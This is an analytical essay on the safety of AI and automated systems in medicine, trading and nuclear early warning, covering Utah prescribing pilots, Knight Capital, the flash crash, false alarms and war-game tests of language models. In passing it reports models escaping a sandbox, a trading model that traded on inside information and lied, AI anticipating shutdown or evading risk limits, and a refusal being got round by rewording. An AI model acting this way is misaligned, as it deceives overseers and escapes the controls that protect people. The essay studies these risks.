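Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72, and the reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of those. The AI passed the other 28 to a doctor. The reviewers thought that about 19 of these referrals were justified and about 9 were too cautious.

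Doctronic also reports that doctors found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor approved it, so the second review could only raise the figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they relied on the information that the AI had collected. If a patient's kidneys were failing and the patient did not know, the AI and the reviewer might both miss it. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* lists better access to medical records and an outside evaluation among its later changes.

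About three months after Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in Utah, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the risk in cases where the AI and doctors disagreed as minor to moderate at worst. This is weak evidence about rare errors. Under the original plan, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before the AI worked alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A system that made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals on average would have about a 78% chance of making none in the 250 that doctors reviewed.

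One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since some of its referrals were too cautious. That would save patients trouble, but the system could also approve some of the 19 requests in every 100 that it was right to refer.

Utah has since gone further. In October, Nolla Health began using AI there to write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, for the next 400 after they go out, and then at least 10% each month. Mistakes with these drugs are likely to cause little more than dry or red skin, so acne treatment is a safer place to learn how the AI fails, but it will reveal much less about how often an AI would miss a dangerous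 interaction between heart drugs.

### How medicine differs from driving

Developers of medical software often learn about failures late or not at all. A car crash is usually obvious at once, but the MASAI researchers had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may go to another hospital, and the developer may never hear about it. The sepsis study counted only patients whose doctors had ordered antibiotics and tests for infection, so it left out anyone whose sepsis both the model and the doctors had missed. The eye trial avoided this problem by having specialists check everyone, which is too expensive for routine care.

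The human baseline is easier to measure in medicine, because researchers can give doctors and software the same images. In MASAI, two radiologists working without AI caught about 74% of cancers. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye specialists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of diabetic eye disease. A system can therefore do better than current care without being close to perfect. But doctors train specifically to spot rare and dangerous conditions, so a system with a better average could still be worse at those.

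The alternative to an imperfect system may also be no care. Fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States get the eye examinations that doctors recommend. If 45% of patients saw a specialist who caught 73% of eye disease, about a third of all cases would be found. A test that caught 87% and reached 80% of patients at their ordinary clinic would find about 70% of cases, though these patients would still have to see a specialist for treatment.

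The same argument is harder to assess in Utah. Doctronic's chief executive says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication properly, and that difficulty in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Some of those people cannot afford the drugs, so a faster renewal would not help them. The state says it does not yet have robust evidence that the trial benefits patients.

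## Finance

The best-documented failures of automated trading involved programs that followed hand-written rules. One cost the broker Knight Capital about $460 million in 2012, and another contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010. A learned system could fail in many of the same ways, since it can also place thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. But Knight could eventually find its faulty code, whereas a trained model may have no single faulty part. A learned system might also adapt to the safeguards around it, which a fixed rule can't do.

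### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012, Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the loss. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a feature the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

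The feature, called Power Peg, was part of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

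The scheme began on 1 August. Seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

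From about 8 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error called "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

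### What would have prevented the loss?

Knight had already tried fixing failures one at a time. In October 2011, it mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted the quoting system's hours, made the system stop quoting after a trade, and added a test-data check to a checklist. The SEC says these changes were "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". A broader fix, such as a check on orders from every system, might have prevented the much larger loss ten months later.

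Testing Power Peg after the 2005 change could also have revealed the fault. In both this failure and Waymo's trouble with school buses, an existing feature became dangerous after engineers changed something else.

It is less clear that general intelligence would have helped. Software that understood the 97 e-mails might have alerted staff, but so would a simple rule that sent such messages to someone on duty. Once trading began, intelligent people at Knight worked on the problem and made it worse because they had misunderstood the cause.

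A limit that automatically blocked orders would have helped most. Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average. They collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit did not block orders, and the screen staff were watching did not show it, so they had to remember it.

A $2 million limit might have been too strict, since the account also held positions from other sources. But even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $7 million. The program could also have compared the number of incoming and outgoing orders. This check would have revealed that 212 orders were becoming millions, without requiring anyone to understand Power Peg.

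### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives the account of staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

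Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They soon began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This activity led the program to try to sell more. If two firms passed one contract back and forth 100 times, the program would try to sell about nine more, even though there were no new buyers.

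The price fell by about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 over the next six minutes while prices were rising. The same program therefore did far less harm once there were enough buyers.

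Individual shares had a second crisis. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. Some of these firms then stopped trading altogether, leaving few buyers. Other market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, had to keep offers open, so they left token ones at prices such as one cent or $100,000. Some customers' orders to trade at any price went through at these prices. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

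Some dispute the regulators' account of the cause. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants denied that the fund's sale had caused the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it and traded as they had on the previous three days. In 2015, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, just before the crash he had placed thousands of E-Mini orders that he planned to cancel.

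If the fund's program was the main cause, a small repair might have prevented the crash. Within the previous year, the fund had made a sale at least as large using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts of that sale had taken more than five hours. A person might also have slowed down as prices fell. But people at the firms that withdrew did use their judgement. It was sensible for each of them to stop trading when they suspected bad data or a disaster they had not yet heard about, yet the market collapsed because so many stopped at once. The five-second pause did not require anyone to know the cause, though a single recovery is limited evidence that pauses work.

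### Limits that work without a diagnosis

Financial firms and exchanges have several ways to limit the damage from a faulty program before anyone understands the fault. Most of these methods were only partly effective.

An order limit works best as the last check before an order reaches the market, and it has to cover the right orders. Knight blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market price, but this check did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before trading opened. A learned system may also find ways around a limit. Danielsson (2026), an economist at the London School of Economics, warns in the teaching slides *Artificial Intelligence* that AI could find forms of borrowing that official measures do not count, so that a bank would stay within its limits while its risk grew.

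A kill switch disconnects a system, but someone has to decide when to use it. Knight had no procedure for this, so its system kept sending orders while staff looked for the fault. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) doubts that kill switches will work well for AI, because a bank may depend on the system and the AI may anticipate the shutdown. The first reason is stronger. A broker can stop sending orders, but a bank whose software manages its cash still has to make payments, so it needs a simpler backup. The second is more speculative for trading software, though Danielsson's 2026 slides cite a July 2026 OpenAI test in which two models escaped their restricted environment and broke into another company's systems.

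Trading halts give people time to find out what is happening, but they can fail if they cover only one exchange. During the flash crash, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but their prices kept falling as orders went to other markets that may have had fewer buyers. After the crash, regulators introduced a five-minute pause across all US markets for any covered share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. Halts can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before one begins.

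Price bands let trading continue but reject any trade outside a set range, so they would have blocked sales at one cent. They do not help if the price inside the band is badly wrong. On 24 August 2015, even after the reforms that followed the flash crash, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of those shares. Encyclopedia.pub describes the new rules as inadequate that day.

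Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did with the 20,000 trades at extreme prices in 2010. This protected customers who had sold at one cent, but the possibility of cancellation can discourage buyers during a crash. If a firm buys shares at a 65% discount and sells them an hour later at the normal price, and the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold shares it does not own. Market participants told the regulators that this uncertainty affected their willingness to trade. In September 2010, the SEC approved clearer rules, which reduce the problem.

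### Why past crises are poor training data

Financial firms have enormous amounts of data, but very little of it comes from crises. Danielsson says that banks try to maximise profits on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and try to survive on the remaining day. At that rate, ten years of trading, or about 2,500 days, would include two or three days of crisis. A bank's software could have an excellent record on ordinary days without anyone learning much about how it would perform in a crisis.

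Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, write that each crisis is different and that the data do not show how firms and authorities would react to a new one. Simulation therefore helps less in finance than in driving. An engineer simulating a flooded road knows roughly how water behaves, but one simulating a bank run has to guess what other banks will do and whether the central bank will step in.

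Markets also change in response to the models people trade with. Suppose a model learns that a certain stock usually recovers after a 5% fall, so it buys after each such fall. If many firms use the model, they will buy earlier and earlier to beat one another, and the pattern will disappear. Even if the training data was accurate and complete, it could become misleading because firms acted on it.

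Danielsson calls the result "wrong-way risk", because people trust AI more as it does well in normal times, but it has the least information about the times when they need it most. He concludes that AI has no inherent advantage in preventing crises. That may be too strong, since a general model could compare a new situation with many past ones and read far more reports than a person can. But even with better reasoning about the past, a bank would not know what its rivals are about to do.

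### When many firms use the same model

If banks share a model, an error that would have hurt one bank can hurt them all. Suppose each of ten banks uses a model with a 1% chance per year of disastrously misjudging loans. If the errors are independent, three or more banks will make one in the same year only about once in 9,000 years. If all ten use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, all ten will make the error together about once a century. Each bank's model has a 1% annual failure rate in both cases, so testing the banks one at a time would not reveal the difference.

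Danielsson expects most banks to use the same few models because only a handful of companies can afford to build the best ones. Regulators may use them too and miss the same risks. When every bank and the regulator get the same answer, they may take the agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

This is a forecast, and banks using the same model could still get different answers if they gave it different data and goals. People also copy one another. In August 2007, long before today's AI, several funds with similar strategies sold at the same time and lost heavily. Danielsson is probably right that shared models make such episodes more likely, but he does not estimate in his slides by how much.

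Even without a shared error, whether a bank should sell its assets or wait in a crisis depends on what others do. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were slower, and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

Suppose that selling immediately costs a bank $2 billion. Waiting costs nothing if the other banks also wait, but $10 billion if they sell. If p is the chance that they will sell, the bank does better on average by selling when

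10p > 2

or when p is above 20%. If all the banks use similar software, they may all reach 20% at the same moment, and then they all sell. Each system has made the best decision for its own bank, so making each one more intelligent would not solve the problem.

If the central bank could act quickly enough to reduce the loss from waiting to $4 billion, the banks would wait until p reached 50%. But Danielsson argues that official help works at human speed, so software that predicts it will come too late is more likely to sell. He thinks AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Software that waits, or buys while others are selling, would make the market more stable.

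Danielsson and Uthemann reach similar conclusions with a more formal game-theoretic model. They find that AI makes crises faster and more severe by worsening existing weaknesses, including high debt and a shortage of buyers. The model shows what could happen if firms behave as assumed, but it does not measure how often it will happen.

### What regulators know so far

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, told the G20 that authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking AI's risks to the financial system. The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025) reports that the Board still found significant gaps in the authorities' understanding. According to Danielsson's 2026 slides, bank treasury departments, which manage cash and funding, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. In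 a crisis, these departments would have to decide whether to sell or wait.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in March 2026 that the risks from AI would probably increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms used more advanced systems. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank was using simulations to study whether trading agents would copy one another and worsen a sell-off.

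A firm that tests only its own agent can't discover how much further prices fall when many agents share a model than when they use different ones, so this is the right thing to test. A useful result would also need to show how much that difference changes with the assumptions about other traders.

Danielsson describes a study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a language model acting as a trader was told to obey securities law and maximise profits, but traded on inside information and then lied about it. The experiment shows that a written instruction may not constrain a model, but it doesn't show how such a model would behave in a market crash or how often real trading agents would break the law.

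In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board published 12 proposed practices for financial firms, covering areas such as governance, cyber risk and reliance on outside suppliers. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the Board planned a final version for October. The practices are guidance for company boards and senior managers, and the Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that they are not meant as an international standard.

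Human approval is unlikely to fill the gap. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said relying on a person to oversee every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Requiring a person to approve each order would remove most of the benefit of fast trading, and the earlier evidence on human backup suggests the person would miss many errors anyway. People can still set the limits in advance.

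### Who pays for a failure

A trading firm can reasonably accept frequent errors if it can cap the losses, undo them or pay for them itself. Suppose a program makes a mistake once a month and an automatic limit keeps each loss below $50,000. The mistakes then cost less than $600,000 a year, and the firm can decide whether the program earns enough to justify that. It can also improve the program gradually, because no single mistake will ruin the firm.

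Knight's failure did not meet these conditions. Nothing capped the loss, and it left the firm with less capital than regulators require. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades by volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was small compared with its trading loss.

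Limits on individual firms do not cap losses across the financial system. If 100 firms may each sell $1 billion of shares in an hour, together they can sell $100 billion. Cancelling trades after a financial crisis will not bring back the businesses that closed or the jobs people lost. Firms also have too little reason to restrict their software's selling, because a bank that sells first in a crisis protects itself but increases the losses of those that wait.

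Danielsson cites research estimating that financial crises cost trillions of dollars in lost output. A $1 trillion crisis would cost as much as about 2,200 failures like Knight Capital's, so even a very small chance of causing such a crisis could outweigh all of a system's ordinary errors.

Regulators cannot estimate that chance just by counting the failures that firms have survived. Danielsson points out that the same shock can be manageable on a calm day and disastrous during a crisis, when banks are already short of cash and regulators are busy. A mistake that a trading system has made a hundred times without harm in calm markets may cause a crisis in a bad week.

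## Nuclear command and early warning

False alarms of nuclear attack do little harm in calm times but could be disastrous in a crisis. Vice reports that the United States had between 43 and 255 false alarms a year from 1977 to 1983, most of them classified. None led to a launch, but in a few cases bomber crews started their engines.

Warning systems mainly use satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's engine soon after launch, and radars, which pick up the missile later in its flight. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, US satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile from the Soviet Union. Launching from a submarine near the coast could cut that to a few minutes. After officers had assessed an alarm, the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

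### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other US command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how missile crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane left without him. Officers then checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no missiles, and cancelled the alert within minutes. Relations with Moscow were calm enough that some people doubted the warning from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

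Software that simulated an attack during a test had somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape into the live computer, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Defense Department built a separate training facility, which was a sensible repair because it didn't depend on understanding the fault.

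A different fault appeared seven months later, on 3 June 1980. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes it almost minute by minute. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles, then 200, then 2,020. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the same screens showed nothing from the satellites or radars.

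A small computer had been inserting random 2s into a message that should have been a row of zeros. Engineers changed the program to catch a repeat, but three days later the change missed a similar error and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, though Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

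Sources disagree about the date of one famous call. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that a 3 a.m. call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of an attack. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 1980. The hour fits 1980 better, since Forden puts the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. However, Gates blames an exercise tape, which fits 1979.

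On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The satellites were aimed at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and clouds would cause fewer false alarms. That night, the sun, a satellite and the US missile fields lined up in a way that maximised sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the monitoring bunker, judged the alarm false. The Soviet Union later launched more satellites, apparently to get a second angle on the same missile fields.

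The alarm of 25 January 1995 came from a real rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. To Russian radar technicians, it looked like a submarine-launched missile meant to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device for consulting his military advisers. Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack, which may overstate the danger. He is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no massive attack, because Russian satellites were still watching the US missile fields.

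### Did Petrov need general intelligence?

Whether Petrov's decision shows that only a thinking person can handle a rare exception depends on what he actually did, which is disputed, and on whether something simpler could have done it. The evidence seems strong because Petrov understood the situation and was right when the computer, following its program, was wrong.

Forden quotes Petrov as saying that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. By another account, the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov called to say that it was false. At least three more command centres would then have assessed the alarm, and, by the same account, Soviet forces planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own soil before launching. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles. Petrov made the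 right decision under great pressure, but nobody knows whether a different one would have led to war.

His reasons are clearer. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and that he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar also showed nothing, although it would have detected any missiles some minutes later than the satellites. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, so his main inference, that five missiles were not a real attack, took only one step.

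Engineers could have written his reasoning as two rules. One rejects an alarm that shows fewer than, say, 50 missiles. The other rejects an alarm if a second kind of sensor should have detected the attack by now and has not.

| Alarm | Apparent attack | Rejected for too few missiles? | Rejected for lack of a second sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Massive | No | Yes |
| 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles | No | Yes |
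| 1983 | Five missiles | Yes | Yes, after some minutes |
| 1995 | One missile | Yes | Only in part |

In 1995, the satellites could show that no massive attack was coming from the United States, but they were not set up to detect a single missile from a submarine off Norway. In the other three cases, checking a second sensor would have been enough to identify the false alarm, and officers dismissed both American alarms this way. Petrov's argument that there were too few missiles for a real attack would have failed in 1979 and 1980, and also in 1983 if the sunlight had looked like 500 launches instead of five.

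Such rules are much easier to write after a false alarm. They can also be dangerous, because an enemy who knew that Russia ignored single missiles could begin an attack with one that blinded its radars, as the technicians feared in 1995. But Petrov's reasoning had the same weakness. General intelligence is valuable for designing these checks and for noticing problems they miss, but these four alarms do not show that it is needed at the moment of decision.

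Petrov's case also cannot be used to estimate how often people get such decisions right, because it is remembered for its outcome. He is famous because he doubted an alarm that turned out to be false. If the United States had really launched five missiles, the same reasoning would have been a historic blunder. If an officer had wrongly confirmed an alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no one left to record it. Officers dismissed hundreds of American alarms without becoming famous.

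### How likely is a wrongly confirmed attack?

Suppose that there is one serious false alarm a year, and that the whole process of checking it, including sensors, software and people, wrongly confirms one in 1,000. The chance of at least one wrongly confirmed attack in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%

A process that is right 99.9% of the time would therefore have about a 10% chance of confirming an attack that wasn't happening. The chance would be 63% if the process wrongly confirmed one alarm in 100, and 1% if it wrongly confirmed one in 10,000. A false confirmation would not necessarily start a war, since a leader could still decide not to retaliate.

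The calculation assumes that every alarm is equally easy to dismiss. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if tensions had been high or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with them. Suppose that in one year of the century a severe crisis raises the chance of wrongly confirming an alarm from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The risk for the century then rises to about 18%, so one bad year adds nearly as much risk as the other 99 years together. An alert on one side can also trigger an alert on the other. When reporters asked about this risk in 1980, a US defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

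In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a more detailed version of this calculation for the United States and Russia. They treated false alarms as random events occurring at an average rate, then used a fault tree, a diagram of everything that must go wrong in sequence before a launch. The sequence might start with a research rocket or a faulty chip. The model uses different figures for calm and tense periods.

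Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Over a century, the low end gives about a 2% chance of war, the median about 60%, and the high end near certainty. The range is wide partly because there is little public data on how often officers convened to assess alarms, as they note in an appendix. The years of peace don't narrow it much either. The warning systems in the model had been in use for about 37 years, and even with a 0.9% annual risk, the chance of going that long without such a war is about 72%.

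Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, estimates the risk of a full-scale nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. If both this figure and the central estimate for false alarms between two countries were right, those false alarms would account for nearly all the risk. That seems unlikely, since a war could also begin with a deliberate attack or escalate from a conventional war. The two estimates are compatible only because both are so uncertain. RAND, a US research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

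Barrett and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the risk, such as having both countries lower their alert level part of the time. This would make them less likely to conclude that an event was an attack, and it doesn't require better software or wiser officers. But the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the three researchers worked, cautions against doing this before studying the effect on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war.

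### Why failures can't be fixed one by one

Engineers repaired particular causes of false alarms by moving training off the live system, replacing a faulty computer and adding satellites with a different view. These broad repairs look better than the narrow one, a program change in June 1980 that was meant to catch one known error but missed it within three days. Yet none of these repairs could perfect the final judgement about whether an attack is real.

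Developers have no example of a real nuclear missile attack to train a program on. A program trained on the record of past alarms could get every case right by always answering "false alarm". Simulated attacks can fill the gap, but they contain only what planners expect, and a simulated attack caused the 1979 false alarm.

A government also has no safe way to test such software fully, because the first serious failure could kill the people who would otherwise learn from it. A robotaxi company can start with a few cars, and a hospital can have doctors check the software's first prescriptions. A government could have new software assess alarms alongside its officers, but after ten peaceful years it would know only how the software handled false alarms in peacetime.

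False alarms are frequent enough for engineers to study, and software could probably be trained to dismiss more of them. But each change that makes a system quicker to dismiss an alarm could also raise the chance that it misses a real attack, and no data shows by how much. Defense Secretary Harold Brown saw a similar risk in people, and told President Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one.

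### Language models in simulated crises

Defence ministries are exploring AI for analysis and planning, so researchers have begun testing language models in simulated nuclear crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations in war games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in those games escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

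In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed state. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

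Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the two sets of games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, someone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

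A change of language can have a similar effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. The prompt told the models to win and did not mention civilians. When its side was already certain to win without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the prompt in English, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

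Jensen and colleagues used the largest set of questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

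GPT-5.2 took part in all three recent experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state over many turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state with limited time | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move when launching guarantees victory | 100% of runs |

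Some of the gap comes from differences in units. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about a quarter of games. Most of the rest probably comes from differences between the tasks, so none of these percentages can be taken as the model's general rate of nuclear use.

The main objection to all these experiments is that a model's play in a game may not predict its advice in a real crisis. Launching was the winning move in Touchent's game, so a model that launched may only have been playing well. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played once the same decision was a move in a game. This supports the objection, but it also shows that rewording a request can get around a refusal, and military planners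 regularly use war games.

The experiments also differ from the four false alarms in that they test what a model would do in a crisis, while the officers had to work out whether there was an attack at all. A more relevant test would give a model conflicting satellite and radar readings and measure how often it confirmed a false attack or dismissed a real one. Payne's experiment comes closest, because its accident rule meant a model had to judge whether its opponent's escalation was deliberate.

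### What governments have promised

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not. India restated its position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

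Governments agree less about human control of anything beyond the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, although all four have promised human control of nuclear use. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope.

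In December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in early warning. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Even the existing promises are vague. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that states have no shared definition of "human control" or "human in the loop". The Soviet Perimeter system shows why the definition matters. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and no contact with the country's leaders, a few people in a bunker could send launch orders to missiles across the country. A human would have made the final decision, but automation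 would have handled most of the steps leading up to it.

### What a person sees before deciding

A promise that a person will decide leaves open what information that person will have. A president with only a few minutes cannot examine the evidence in detail and must rely on reports from officers and machines. If AI has wrongly concluded that an attack is under way, or has left a peaceful option off the list, the president can make a decision that seems reasonable but rests on bad information. People also tend to trust automated advice too much, as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did.

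AI might also help. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees possible benefits in planning, maintenance and weapon safety, if people still make the critical decisions. Software that quickly recognised a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could give a leader more time. SIPRI agrees that AI can improve early warning, but adds that it speeds up decisions and brings new vulnerabilities. If governments used the time saved to decide faster, they would have less time to discover a mistake.

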